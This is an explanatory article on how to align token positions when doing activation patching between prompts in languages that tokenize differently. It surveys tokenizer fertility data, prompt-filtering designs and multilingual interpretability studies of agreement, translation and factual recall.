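# Aligning token positions for activation patching between languages that tokenize differently

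## Why the tokens of two translated prompts do not line up

Activation patching is an experimental method for studying neural networks. A researcher runs a language model on one prompt, copies some of its activations (the numbers it computes along the way) into its run on a different prompt, and observes how the output changes. If the second run would have answered "Berlin" and the copied activations change the answer to "Paris", those activations carried information about the answer in a form the model can use. Researchers who study multilingual models use the method to look for shared mechanisms, where the same components do the same job in more than one language.

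When two English prompts have the same structure, there is little doubt about where to write the copied activations. "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is" differ in one word, and every other word is in the same position. If one of the prompts is translated, the positions no longer match. The researcher then has to supply a position mapping, a rule for which positions in one prompt correspond to which in the other, and results attributed to the model may partly reflect this rule.

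### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

A language model receives its text in tokens. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into units from a fixed vocabulary, which in recent models runs from about a hundred thousand entries to more than a quarter of a million. A token may be a whole word, a punctuation mark, or only part of a word, in which case it is a subword. Take the English prompt "The capital of France is", which calls for "Paris" as its next word, and the Turkish "Fransa'nın başkenti", literally "France's capital", which can lead to the same answer. They might come out of a tokenizer like this:

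| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | The | capital | of | France | is | | |
| Turkish | Fran | sa | ' | nın | baş | kent | i |

These splits are illustrative. A particular tokenizer may keep "Fransa" whole or split "başkenti" somewhere else, and many models put a special token in front of both prompts. In the Turkish prompt, the apostrophe separates a proper name from its ending, "nın" is the genitive ending ("of"), "başkent" means "capital", and the final "i" marks the capital as belonging to something, roughly "its".

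For every token position the model keeps a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and each layer adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, describe the update at position $i$ and layer $j$ as a sum, which in shorthand reads

$$h_i^{(j)} = f_j\big(h_{\le i}^{(j-1)}\big) + h_i^{(j-1)}$$

where $f_j$ stands for everything layer $j$ does, and $h_{\le i}^{(j-1)}$ for the vectors that the layer before left at positions 1 to $i$. Nothing after position $i$ enters the sum. Attention, the operation that moves information between positions, is causal in these models: a position can draw on itself and on what stands before it, never on what follows. The vector at "France" in the English prompt can therefore hold something about "The capital of", while the vector at "capital" can hold nothing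 about France, however many layers the model has. After the final layer the model turns the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token. The prediction "Paris" thus comes out of the last prompt token, which is "is" in the English prompt and "i" in the Turkish one.

### What the patching formula leaves open

The prompt that supplies the activation is the source prompt, $S$, and the prompt whose run receives it is the target prompt, $T$. Patching the residual stream at layer $j$ means setting

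$$h_i^{(j)}(T) = h_{i'}^{(j)}(S)$$

and letting the model finish the target run from there. Both sides carry the same layer number, but the positions $i$ and $i'$ are free. All the vectors in a layer have the same length, so any pair will do as far as the arithmetic goes. A researcher can copy the vector at "of" into the position of "kent"; the program will run without an error and return a number that looks like any other result.

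Dumas and colleagues chose the pair in two different ways in one study. Their prompts asked Llama 2 7B to translate single words, with a source prompt going, for example, from German to Italian and a target prompt from French to Chinese. In one experiment, $i$ and $i'$ were the last tokens of the prompts. In another, they were the last tokens of the words the model had to translate. Both choices work for prompts of unequal length because each pairs one recognizable position in each prompt and leaves the others unpaired.

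Pairing every position is harder, as the France prompts show. The English prompt has five tokens and the Turkish prompt has seven. Counting from the left pairs "The" with "Fran", "capital" with "sa", "of" with the apostrophe, "France" with "nın" and "is" with "baş", and leaves "kent" and "i" over. Counting from the right pairs the two last prompt tokens, but it also pairs "France" with "kent" and "capital" with "nın". Neither method pairs "France" with any part of "Fransa". Pairing by meaning is difficult even for a bilingual reader, because "France" is one token and "Fransa" is two, "of" corresponds loosely to the two suffixes "nın" and "i", and neither "The" nor "is" has a counterpart.

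The two prompts also end at different grammatical points. "The capital of France is" ends on a verb, and a name is a natural continuation. The Turkish prompt ends on a suffix in the middle of a noun phrase. "Paris" can follow, but so can another suffix (başkentinde means "in its capital") or a word that makes the phrase the subject of a different sentence. The model has to spread its probability over more kinds of continuation, so "Paris" may score lower in Turkish even if the model retrieves the fact in the same way. Pairing the last prompt tokens is sensible because the model predicts what follows the prompt at both positions, but the two prediction tasks differ slightly.

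The word order also differs. English names the relation first and then the country, at position 4, while Turkish names the country first, at positions 1 and 2, and then the relation. Adding or removing a token would make the prompts the same length but would not change the order. Because attention is causal, the order also affects what a vector can contain. The vector at "France" can encode that the question is about a capital, while the vector at "sa" cannot.

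### How a vocabulary comes to cut one language more finely

Word order depends on the languages themselves, but differences in token count come largely from how engineers build vocabularies. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in the training text into a new token. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) works through the string "she_shakes_shoes", with underscores for spaces. The pair "s" and "h" occurs three times and becomes "sh". Next "_" and "sh" merge into "_sh", and then "e" and "s" into "es". The sixteen characters are now nine tokens: sh, e, _sh, a, k, es, _sh, o, es. The letters "sh" have one token at the start of the text and another after a space, so even within one language the same letters can receive different tokens. Another method,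 the unigram model, starts with a large set of candidate tokens and repeatedly discards those whose removal least reduces the probability of the training text.

Both methods choose vocabulary entries by frequency. Most of the text is in English, so English words get their own entries, while a word from a language with little text has to be built from fragments. *TabiBERT* (2025) compares a multilingual tokenizer with 256,000 entries to the tokenizer of TabiBERT, a Turkish language model, which was trained on text that was 95 per cent Turkish. On Turkish text, the multilingual tokenizer used 41 per cent more tokens per word. The paper attributes the gap to the small share of Turkish in multilingual training text, about 1.3 per cent of one large collection. Turkish also expresses much of its grammar through chains of suffixes, and *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) adds that subword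 tokenizers can split roots and suffixes in places that correspond only weakly to linguistic units. In practice, a researcher may therefore find words split less neatly than "Fransa" and "nın" in the example.

Training tokenizers on equal amounts of text does not equalize token counts across languages. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes about 7,000 single-language tokenizers covering 97 languages, trained with the same amount of text for every language and matched vocabulary sizes. Token counts for translations of the same sentences still varied widely. Training on parallel text (translations of the same content) did not meaningfully narrow the gap for the seven languages tested. Vocabulary size and the treatment of spaces did make a difference. Most tokenizers first cut the text at every space and never merge across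 one, so a prompt needs at least one token per word. The English prompt about France has five words, so it needs at least five tokens under this rule. The Turkish one has two words, and a large enough vocabulary could bring it down to two tokens, or a few more if the tokenizer also cuts at the apostrophe. The Turkish prompt would then have fewer tokens than the English one instead of more, and the positions would still not line up.

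Even in recent tokenizers, languages differ in fertility, the average number of tokens per word. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) measures fertility for Bashkir, a relative of Turkish that also builds words from chains of suffixes. It reports between 3.80 and 4.81 for the tokenizers of Mistral-7B and YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, and 7.80 for that of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

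For the larger European languages the most useful figures come from Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, because they rest on parallel text. He ran six tokenizers, including those of GPT-4o, Llama 4, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3, over the same news sentences in each language:

| Language | Mean tokens per word | Lowest tokenizer | Highest tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.23 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
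| French | 1.52 | 1.40 | 1.67 |
| German | 1.76 | 1.55 | 1.98 |
| Polish | 2.25 | 1.88 | 2.60 |
| Hungarian | 2.71 | 2.21 | 3.14 |
| Finnish | 2.99 | 2.61 | 3.41 |
| Greek | 3.09 | 2.29 | 5.73 |

Ovcharov did not measure Turkish, but Hungarian and Finnish, which also build words from suffixes, average a little under three tokens per word. The France example, with 3.5 tokens per Turkish word and exactly one per English word, therefore probably shows a somewhat larger gap than ordinary text would.

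Newer models still use more tokens per word for some languages than for English. In August 2026, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues measured nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, in *Language Equality has a Price*. They found 1.4 to 1.9 tokens per word for English and the large western European languages, and 2.6 to 3.1 for Finnish, Hungarian, Greek and several others. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports that the Gemma 4 tokenizer uses 2.55 tokens per word for Yoruba and 1.85 for Hausa, compared with 1.23 for English.

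The token counts within a row of the table differ between models, which matters to anyone patching more than one. Ovcharov shows that Gemma 2 splits the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" into four tokens and Qwen3 splits it into nine. Llama 3.3 splits it into four and DeepSeek V3 into eight, even though their vocabularies are about the same size. A list of corresponding positions made for one model therefore can't be reused for another, even with identical prompts.

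Tokens per word is hard to compare across languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) counts tokens per character because Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Burmese do not separate words with spaces. Gubler (2026), in *Tokka-Bench*, counts words in some scripts and characters in others, and warns that the figures are reliable only for comparing tokenizers within one language. Even in languages that use spaces, words carry different amounts of meaning. Arnett and colleagues cite a single word of Eastern Canadian Inuktitut that means "They wanted to catch a walrus". The France prompts show a smaller difference of the same kind. The Turkish prompt uses three and a half times as many tokens per word as the English one, but only 1.4 times as many tokens in total.

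A patching experiment needs the token count of a translated text relative to the original. A 2023 study by Petrov and colleagues, as Gubler recounts, found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens for equivalent content. Ratios have come down since. Churchill and Skiena find that the average Hindi sentence takes 1.59 times as many tokens as its English counterpart with GPT-4o's tokenizer, released in 2024, compared with 7.51 times as many with GPT-2's. Amharic still takes 5.91 times as many with GPT-4o's. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) applies the same GPT-4o tokenizer to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and reports a similar ratio for Amharic, 6.8, but its ratio for Vietnamese is 3.6, compared with Churchill and Skiena's 1.50. Because ratios can differ this much between texts even with the same tokenizer, published averages suggest that there will be a mismatch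 but predict its size poorly, so the researcher has to count the tokens of the actual prompts.

### Two designs, and where each needs a mapping

Experiments on shared mechanisms follow one of two designs. In direct cross-language patching, the source and target prompts are in different languages. For example, the source might be "The capital of France is" and the target "Almanya'nın başkenti" ("Germany's capital"), which the model should complete with "Berlin". The researcher copies a vector from the English run into the Turkish run and checks whether the Turkish run now predicts "Paris". If it does, the Turkish computation could use a vector computed from English text.

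Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, patched activations from English prompts about countries and their capitals into French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese prompts. They took the vector at the last subword of the country's name in English and wrote it to the last subword of the country's name in the other language, locating that position separately for each language. Unusually, the two prompts went through separate models, each trained on a single language, so they also had to rotate the vector from one model's coordinates into the other's. Patching within one multilingual model doesn't require this rotation, but the positions still have to be matched.

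In activation patching, the mapping between token positions is part of the intervention, so the researcher must choose it before the run and rerun the model to try another. The choice of mapping also makes a null result hard to interpret. If copying the activation vector from "France" into the Turkish prompt changes nothing, the two languages may represent countries differently, or the vector may have been copied to a token from which later layers no longer take information about the country.

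In within-language patching, activations never cross from one language to the other. The researcher patches from "The capital of Germany is" into "The capital of France is", separately patches from "Almanya'nın başkenti" into "Fransa'nın başkenti", and compares what came out. For each layer $j$ and position $i$ the effect can be, for instance, the rise in the log-probability of the answer that belongs to the source prompt:

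$$e(j,i) = \log P_{\text{patched}}(\text{Berlin}) - \log P_{\text{unpatched}}(\text{Berlin})$$

This produces a map for each language showing where patching matters. Researchers can measure smaller parts of the model, such as single attention heads, in the same way and assemble the ones that matter into a circuit, the set of components and connections that carries out the task. Large effects in the same components in both languages count as evidence of sharing. This evidence differs from a successful direct patch, because a component can matter in both languages even if the vectors it writes in one cannot replace those it writes in the other.

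Comparing the English and Turkish maps requires aligning their token positions. For a 32-layer model, the English map is a 32-by-5 grid and the Turkish map is a 32-by-7 grid, so the researcher must decide which columns correspond before comparing them cell by cell. A poor alignment spoils the comparison but doesn't affect the measurements, so the researcher can try another alignment without rerunning the model. If the maps record only which heads matter, with their effects summed over all positions, the comparison needs no alignment.

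Activation patching needs aligned token positions even within a single language. "Fransa" and "Almanya" may differ in token count, which would put every later token in the two Turkish prompts out of alignment. Researchers therefore often discard prompts whose token counts do not match before patching.

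## Building prompts whose token positions already match

Selecting prompts in which corresponding words already occupy corresponding positions also works across languages. Each copied vector then has an obvious destination, so the researcher needs no mapping rule. However, this selection skews the sample. If the tokenizer splits Finnish words more often than English ones, the selection excludes more Finnish words, and the remaining words may not behave like the excluded ones.

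### Keeping only single-token words

The simplest filter keeps only words that the tokenizer encodes as a single token. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, applied it to subject-verb agreement ("the athlete investigates" but "the athletes investigate") in English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They set one neuron at a time to the value it would have had with a subject of the other number, and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the other verb form. Subjects and verbs had to be one token each, which limited the study to very frequent words in languages with plenty of training text. They left out XLM-R because its tokenizer split so many of their nouns and verbs. Some sentence types yielded very few usable examples, so they wrote a second set with shorter, more common words ("cats" for "managers"),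 and the results were consistent. This is a useful check on the choice of words, but the subjects and verbs in both sets are single tokens, so the comparison cannot show how the filter itself affects the results.

The restriction was partly due to scoring. Mueller and colleagues note that next-token prediction models tend to assign higher probability to continuations with fewer tokens. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025), which studied mostly small English models, also found that a string receives significantly more probability as one subword than when the tokenizer splits it. Comparing the logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) of a whole English answer with that of the first piece of a Turkish one is therefore risky. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) avoids filtering the answers by scoring the complete token sequence. Scoring only the first token would not distinguish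 "organ" from "organizer" if both start with the same token. Multiple-choice prompts also avoid the problem because the answer is a single letter.

In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) chose Gemma 2B because its vocabulary of 256,000 tokens includes many non-English words as single tokens. They took their English sentences from an existing dataset of pairs in which one sentence has a singular subject and the other a plural one, so "has" should follow one and "have" the other. For Spanish, they had GPT-4 generate nouns and verbs, removed every word that the tokenizer split, and built sentences in the same style.

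They patched within each language and got very similar maps. In early layers the information about number was at the subject noun, and around layer 13 attention carried it to the last prompt token. Head 7 in layer 13 (L13H7) had the largest effect in English and also favoured the correct verb in Spanish. A second head, L17H4, helped in both languages, and L17H7 worked against the correct form in both. The languages differed in the feed-forward block of layer 17, which contributed notably more in Spanish. One of its neurons promoted plural verbs in several non-English languages.

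To test whether the head also writes the same signal in both languages, the researchers took the main direction along which the English outputs of L13H7 varied, which separated singular from plural subjects, and added or subtracted it in Spanish sentences at the last prompt token $n$:

$$\text{Attn}^{13,7}_n \leftarrow \text{Attn}^{13,7}_n \pm \alpha\,\text{PC1}_{\text{English}}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength. Adding the direction made the model predict plural Spanish verbs after singular subjects, and subtracting it did the reverse. This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the matching maps, and it does not depend on aligning words inside the sentence, because the intervention takes place at the last prompt token. Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B showed the same general pattern with a different head in each. Ferrando and Costa-jussà acknowledge as limitations that they studied one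 model family, which they picked for its vocabulary, and two languages that are not very distant from each other.

Fewer words pass the filter when they must be single tokens in two languages. Ruochen Zhang and colleagues had 62 such verbs in a 2025 comparison.

### Using one template in every language

Even when every word is a single token, word order can differ between languages. A fixed template keeps the order the same as far as grammar permits. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lays out sentences in seven languages as rows of slots. The English row "I know that she saw the" has slots for the opening, "that" (or "what"), "she", "saw" and the word after it. The German row, "Ich weiß, dass sie das", has an empty slot where English has "saw", because the German verb comes at the end of the clause. Without the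 empty slot, matching words by counting from the left would pair "saw" with "das", although German has nothing to compare with "saw" at that point.

Slots align words or phrases, but they align tokens only by chance. French fills the "saw" slot with two words, "a vu", so a researcher who wants one vector per slot still has to choose which token to take it from.

### Keeping verb pairs that differ only in the final token

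The largest study to rely on matched prompts is *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar et al., August 2026). Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues asked whether models use the same attention heads for present-tense agreement in different languages. They started with verbs in 34 languages and tested six models from five families: BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

Their English template is "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun] [conjugation]". The Spanish version for *comer* ("eat") begins "Conjugación del verbo comer en presente: Yo", and the model should continue with "como" ("I eat"). Turkish puts the infinitive first, so the openings of the prompts do not line up across languages, but the endings roughly do, because the pronoun and then the verb follow the colon.

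The patching itself stays within one language. A clean prompt has the pronoun for the desired form, and a corrupted prompt has a different pronoun. To keep these two aligned, the researchers retained a verb only if its two forms differ in the final token and nowhere else. They ran the filter separately for each model. Their Spanish examples show how it works:

| Verb | Form with "yo" (I) | Form with "tú" (you) | Filter |
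|---|---|---|---|
| comer | como | comes | keeps |
| meter | met + o | met + es | keeps |
| esconder | es + con + do | es + con + des | keeps |
| conocer | con + oz + co | con + oces | discards |

This filter is less strict than a single-token rule, since it keeps "escondo", which is split into three tokens. But it also has a bias, because it tends to exclude verbs whose stems change, and languages differ in how many of those they have. For example, *conocer* ("know") has an irregular first-person form in which the stem changes before the last token.

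The filter also allows the last prompt token to vary. The model predicts from the pronoun "Yo" when the next token is "como", but from the fragment "met" when the next token is the "o" of "meto". Measurements are therefore taken at a pronoun in languages whose verb forms are mostly single tokens, and inside a word in languages whose verbs are heavily split. Pronoun lengths also need checking, because the Urdu prompts have one word for "we" and two for "they", so comparing only verb forms would not guarantee prompts of equal length.

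A second filter removed prompts where the model failed to produce the right form, and a language was kept for a given model if at least 50 prompts remained. Five languages dropped out altogether: Irish, Persian, Slovenian, Ukrainian and Welsh. Of the 29 that remained, 24 mark agreement in the tested forms, English marks it only in the third person singular, and Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish do not mark it. Each remaining combination of language and model had between 96 and 2,400 prompts, and the researchers patched 50 for each contrast.

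For each attention head they copied its output from the clean run into the corrupted run and scored the effect in two ways. Target-logit recovery is the average rise in the logit of the clean token. It also works in Swedish, where the verb is "talar" whatever the pronoun. Minimal-pair recovery uses the difference between the two competing endings. With $\Delta$ for the logit of the clean ending minus that of the corrupted one, the score for a head is

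$$M_{\text{pair}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. A head that does nothing scores 0, and a head that restores the whole preference for the clean ending scores 1.

The result for each language is a map with one number per head and no position axis. Gidi and colleagues took absolute values and computed the Pearson correlation between the maps of two languages in the same model. The average over all pairs of conjugating languages was 0.59 for minimal-pair recovery, with a standard deviation of 0.32. It varied with the contrast:

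| Contrast | Restoring the second form | Restoring the first form |
|---|---|---|
| I / you (singular) | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| I / he | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| we / they | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| he / they | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Correlations were lower and more variable with target-logit recovery, and lower still between conjugating and non-conjugating languages. In all six models, English was more like the conjugating languages in the third person singular, where its own verbs change. Heads that ranked in the top 20 for both languages in a pair also divided their attention similarly among the pronoun, infinitive and remaining tokens (mean similarity about 0.93).

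A correlation of 0.59 is substantial, but the large standard deviation means that some pairs of languages share far less than the average. Taking absolute values also makes a head that promotes the right ending in one language look the same as a head that suppresses it in another. The tokenization filter also complicates the contrast between conjugating and non-conjugating languages, because it applied only to the conjugating group. The English result is more convincing on this point because it compares forms within one language.

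The paper lists other limits. It examines attention heads but not the feed-forward blocks, which may be important downstream. Its prompts resemble entries in a grammar book, so the same heads may matter less in ordinary sentences. It covers only one grammatical phenomenon, and only cases where the model answered correctly.

### Swapping one word inside an unchanged sentence

Code-mixed prompts confine the mismatch to one word. The sentence stays in one language and only the word of interest changes, as in "The capital of Fransa is". With "Fransa" split in two as before, this prompt has six tokens and the English prompt has five, but "The", "capital", "of" and "is" are the same tokens in both. We can pair these correctly by counting from the left for tokens before the name and from the right for tokens after it. We still have to decide how to match the two tokens of "Fransa" to the single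 token of "France".

In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) built such statements from a dataset of facts in 53 languages. For instance, they kept the English prompt "Paris is the capital of" but replaced "Paris" with its name in another language. A consistent model should rank the same answers highest for both versions, whether or not they are true.

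For Tamil and Arabic names, they also patched the mixed run by copying in the activations of selected feed-forward layers from the all-English run, from the $i$-th token to the $i$-th token. If the English name is one token and the Arabic name two, this rule copies the activation from "is" into the second half of the name and misaligns every later word by one position. Consistency rose in the larger encoder and encoder-decoder models and in the small Llama model, but the other sizes gained little. Misplaced activations may have contributed to these uneven gains, but the published results are not enough to tell. Counting positions from the end of the prompt would have aligned the shared words after the name.

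Code-mixing aligns token positions by giving up most of the second language. In "The capital of Fransa is", the question, the grammar and the answer are all English, and "Fransa'nın" has lost its genitive ending. A successful patch shows that the model can use a Turkish name in an English computation, but not how it handles "başkenti". Maps of the two runs will also overlap partly because both prompts contain the same English words. Ai and colleagues repeated their consistency measurements with French, Armenian and Vietnamese sentences and found similar patterns. This makes it less likely that the patterns are peculiar to English, but it does not change what the design can test.

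### Whether filtering exaggerates sharing

The first reason for suspicion is how a model processes a split word. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) artificially split English words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token, so that "poor" became "po" and "or". They paired splits that share their last token, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". The model rebuilt "poor" well and "error" badly, and they patched from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the attention output of layer 1 at the last token closed 53 per cent of the gap between the two runs. A comparable measure gave 51 per cent for split words and 6 per cent for ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". Attention brings in a signal from the earlier token, and the feed-forward block then combines it with the last token.

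When a word is a single token, the model doesn't have to assemble it from pieces. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports significantly different attention patterns for split and unsplit words in the same model. If the model needs this assembly step often for Turkish but rarely for English, keeping only single-token words removes a real difference between the languages and makes their processing look more shared than it is for ordinary Turkish and English.

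That conclusion may not hold, because languages with many split words may assemble them with the same heads. The filter would then hide sharing instead of exaggerating it. Busigin and Pinter studied only English, so their results can't be used to tell which is the case. They found that in Llama-like models (those with rotary position encoding), assembly takes one to five layers, and a word split into three subwords takes about three layers more than a word split into two. The filter is therefore more likely to distort findings about the first few layers than a finding about layer 13.

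The filter also selects for frequency. Arnett, Rivière and colleagues (2024), in *Different Tokenization Schemes Lead to Comparable Performance in Spanish Number Agreement*, studied about 2,400 Spanish plurals in a Spanish version of the BERT model and found that single-token plurals were significantly more frequent than split ones. Accuracy hardly depended on the split. The model chose a plural article for 96 to 98 per cent of plural nouns, whether they were single tokens, split as usual, or split in a way the researchers imposed. The researchers note that different mechanisms could still produce equal accuracy, and they leave causal tests to future work.

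*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of frequency. It extracts a separate circuit for each of four frequency bands, with 703 tokens of matched character length in each band, and reports that a control circuit did not differ significantly from the frequency-specific ones. This is mildly reassuring for prompt sets that favor common words. All the items are single tokens, so the paper does not test the effect of splitting a word into several tokens.

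### Whether leaving words in creates false differences

Without a filter, the opposite error becomes possible. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese and traced how groups of learned features lead to an answer. The more a language's words were split, the weaker the links from its tokens to the feature groups that produce the answer ($r = -0.82$). Arabic averaged 1.97 tokens per word, compared with 1.53 for English, and much of the early-layer processing of Arabic went into reassembling words. In the middle layers, Arabic still had the same shared structure as the other languages. In one task where the model failed in Arabic, strengthening the relevant features restored the right answer.

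The model uses the same mechanism for Arabic at lower strength, but a researcher who saw only the weak Arabic effects might conclude that the mechanism is different. Five languages provide only weak evidence for the correlation, though, and Arabic also differs from English in script and word structure.

Other studies find that token count has much less influence. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compared the features that Gemma 3 27B activates for the same content in different scripts, and differences in token count explained about 3 per cent of the variation in overlap. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) found no such relationship in Latin and Cyrillic versions of the same sentences ($r = 0.055$), but those versions differed by only one or two tokens on average, so a correlation would be hard to detect. Ai and colleagues compared XLM-R with a similar model whose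 vocabulary is more than three times as large. Shorter tokenizations of a name were not associated with larger gains in consistency (a rank correlation of 0.06), though token counts had barely changed in many languages.

These low figures concern which features are active or how similar the predictions are. Patching measures the effect of an activation at one position, and it may be more sensitive to word splitting because one fragment of a word can hold only part of the information. Harrasse and colleagues' results suggest this but don't establish it.

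Nobody appears to have measured either bias directly. Doing so would require running the same cross-language patching experiment on filtered and unfiltered words from the same languages. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) reran its experiments on words of exactly two tokens, out of concern that rare words are longer in tokens, and the results agreed with the unfiltered ones. The Spanish verbs in the agreement study include both single-token forms such as "como" and split forms such as "met" + "o", so comparing head maps for the two groups within one language would take little work. Splitting words artificially would be a cleaner test, because each word serves as its own control and frequency cannot differ. The split needs to be chosen carefully, though. Llama 2 7B continues "ad" + "vanced" much as it continues "advanced", but after "advance" +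 "d" it predicts fragments such as "raft", as if the "d" began a new word.

### What to report about the discarded items

For each language and model, a paper should give the number of candidate items, the number left after the tokenization filter, and the number left after any filter on correct answers. The last two should be in separate columns so that readers can distinguish verbs removed because the tokenizer's vocabulary splits them awkwardly from verbs removed because the model isn't competent enough in the language to conjugate them correctly. Gidi and colleagues give the totals after both filters but no count per language for the tokenization filter alone, so a reader cannot tell which filter removed Welsh or Ukrainian.

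Reporting how many items the filter discarded is not enough if they differ in kind from the items it kept. Word frequency, tokens per word, length in characters and regularity of inflection are easy to tabulate for both groups. If the filter keeps 80 per cent of the English nouns and 10 per cent of the Finnish ones, the experiment compares fairly ordinary English words with unusually common and short Finnish words. The researcher can reduce this imbalance by drawing the English items from the same frequency range as the Finnish ones. The researcher can also run the discarded items through the model without patching. If the model does much worse on them, the heads found with the kept words may account for only the easy part of the task in that language.

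## Patching only the last token of the prompt

Every prompt has exactly one last token, whatever its language, length or word order, so a researcher can pair the last tokens of the two prompts and leave all the others unpaired. The positions in the patching formula are then $i = n_T$ and $i' = n_S$, where $n_T$ and $n_S$ are the numbers of tokens in the target and source prompts.

The researcher runs the source prompt once and stores the last token's vector after every layer. They then run the target prompt once per layer, each time replacing its last token's vector at that layer with the stored one. With "The capital of France is" as the source and "Almanya'nın başkenti" ("Germany's capital") as the target, the resulting curve over layers would show from which layer on the Turkish run predicts "Paris" instead of "Berlin".

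The method needs no filter on vocabulary, so words that the tokenizer splits can stay in the sample. Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the last position is the only one whose vector can draw on the whole prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason to look there for any computation that depends on the full input. The model also predicts the next token from this vector, so a patch at this position affects the output most directly.

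### Why both prompts should end in the same way

The last tokens of the two prompts aren't in equivalent positions, even though each prompt has only one. In the English prompt the last token is "is", a separate word that follows the whole question. In the Turkish prompt it is "i", the final piece of "başkenti", and in the early layers the model uses its vector to help recognize the word for "capital". Replacing that vector in an early layer with the one from "is" removes an ending that the model still needs in the Turkish run. If "Berlin" then becomes less likely, the cause may be the damaged word rather than how the model represents capitals.

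A fixed template avoids this. The researcher can ask "Question: What is the capital of Germany? Answer:" in English and "Soru: Almanya'nın başkenti neresidir? Cevap:" in Turkish. Both prompts end in a colon that is not part of any word in the question, and the answer comes next.

Dumas and colleagues tested what such a token holds. Their translation prompts list five pairs of words and then an unfinished sixth, so the last token is the quotation mark that opens the missing translation. They copied its vector out of source prompts that contained no solvable task and checked whether Llama 2 7B could still do the translation in the target prompt:

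| Source prompt | Effect on the target translation |
|---|---|
| Same layout, but random words in random languages | No loss when patching layers 0 to 11 |
| Only a label and the opening quotation mark, no examples | Loss from layer 4 on |
| Random words, with "@" for the quotation marks | Loss in the earliest layers, little in layers 5 to 11 |
| The same "@" prompt with its characters shuffled | Almost complete loss |

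Up to about layer 11, the vector holds little more than a marker for where the answer goes. Patching in these layers does no harm if the source prompt supplies the same kind of marker. A flat curve in the early layers may therefore be due to the shared template, and prompts with different endings can show a drop there even if the model handles the two languages the same way.

### Output language before answer in word translation

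In the main version of this experiment, the German-to-Italian source prompt and the French-to-Chinese target prompt contained different words to translate. If the source word was "book" and the target word was "lemon", the answer could be either word in Italian or Chinese. Dumas and colleagues ran 200 such prompt pairs. For each concept, they added up the probabilities of the first tokens of all its words, and they excluded pairs in which two possible answers could start with the same token.

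| Layer patched | Most probable answer | Taken from the source prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | the Chinese word for "lemon" | nothing |
| 12 to about 16 | "limone" (lemon) | output language |
| about 16 to 31 | "libro" (book) | output language and word |

The middle row is the best evidence of sharing. A vector from a German-to-Italian prompt made the model translate a French word into Italian, so whatever makes later layers answer in Italian does not depend on the input language. The range of layers in which this works is clearer in some models than in others. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, "limone" reached a lower peak, which suggests that the computations of language and word overlap more in these models.

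One of the four possible answers, "book" in Chinese, never became likely. By the layer where the last token's vector encodes the source word, it already encodes the source output language, so patching it copies both. To get the source word in the target language, Dumas and colleagues had to patch at the word to be translated.

### Relation before output language in factual recall

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, applied last-token patching to facts in English and ten other languages. They used two decoder-only models, XGLM and EuroLLM, which read a prompt from left to right, and the encoder-decoder model mT5. In all their cross-language experiments, the source prompt was in English. A fact has a subject (France), a relation (capital of) and an object (Paris), and they varied which of these the two prompts had in common:

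| Source prompt | Target prompt | Informative answer | What the patch moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | The language spoken in Germany is | "Berlin" | the relation, without the object |
| France's capital is | La capital de Alemania es | "Berlin", in English | the output language, without the object |
| France's capital is | El idioma oficial de Francia es | "París", in Spanish | the relation, without the output language |

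The Spanish target prompts mean "The capital of Germany is" and "The official language of France is". The third comparison isn't conclusive alone, because "París" would also appear if the vector already held the object in a language-independent form. In that case, however, the second comparison should also produce "París", and it seldom did. In EuroLLM, answers of that kind appeared in 5.0 per cent of the Spanish pairs, against 34.2 per cent for the target's own object in English. The figures were 0.2 and 25.4 per cent for Turkish, and 4.6 and 63.5 per cent for Russian.

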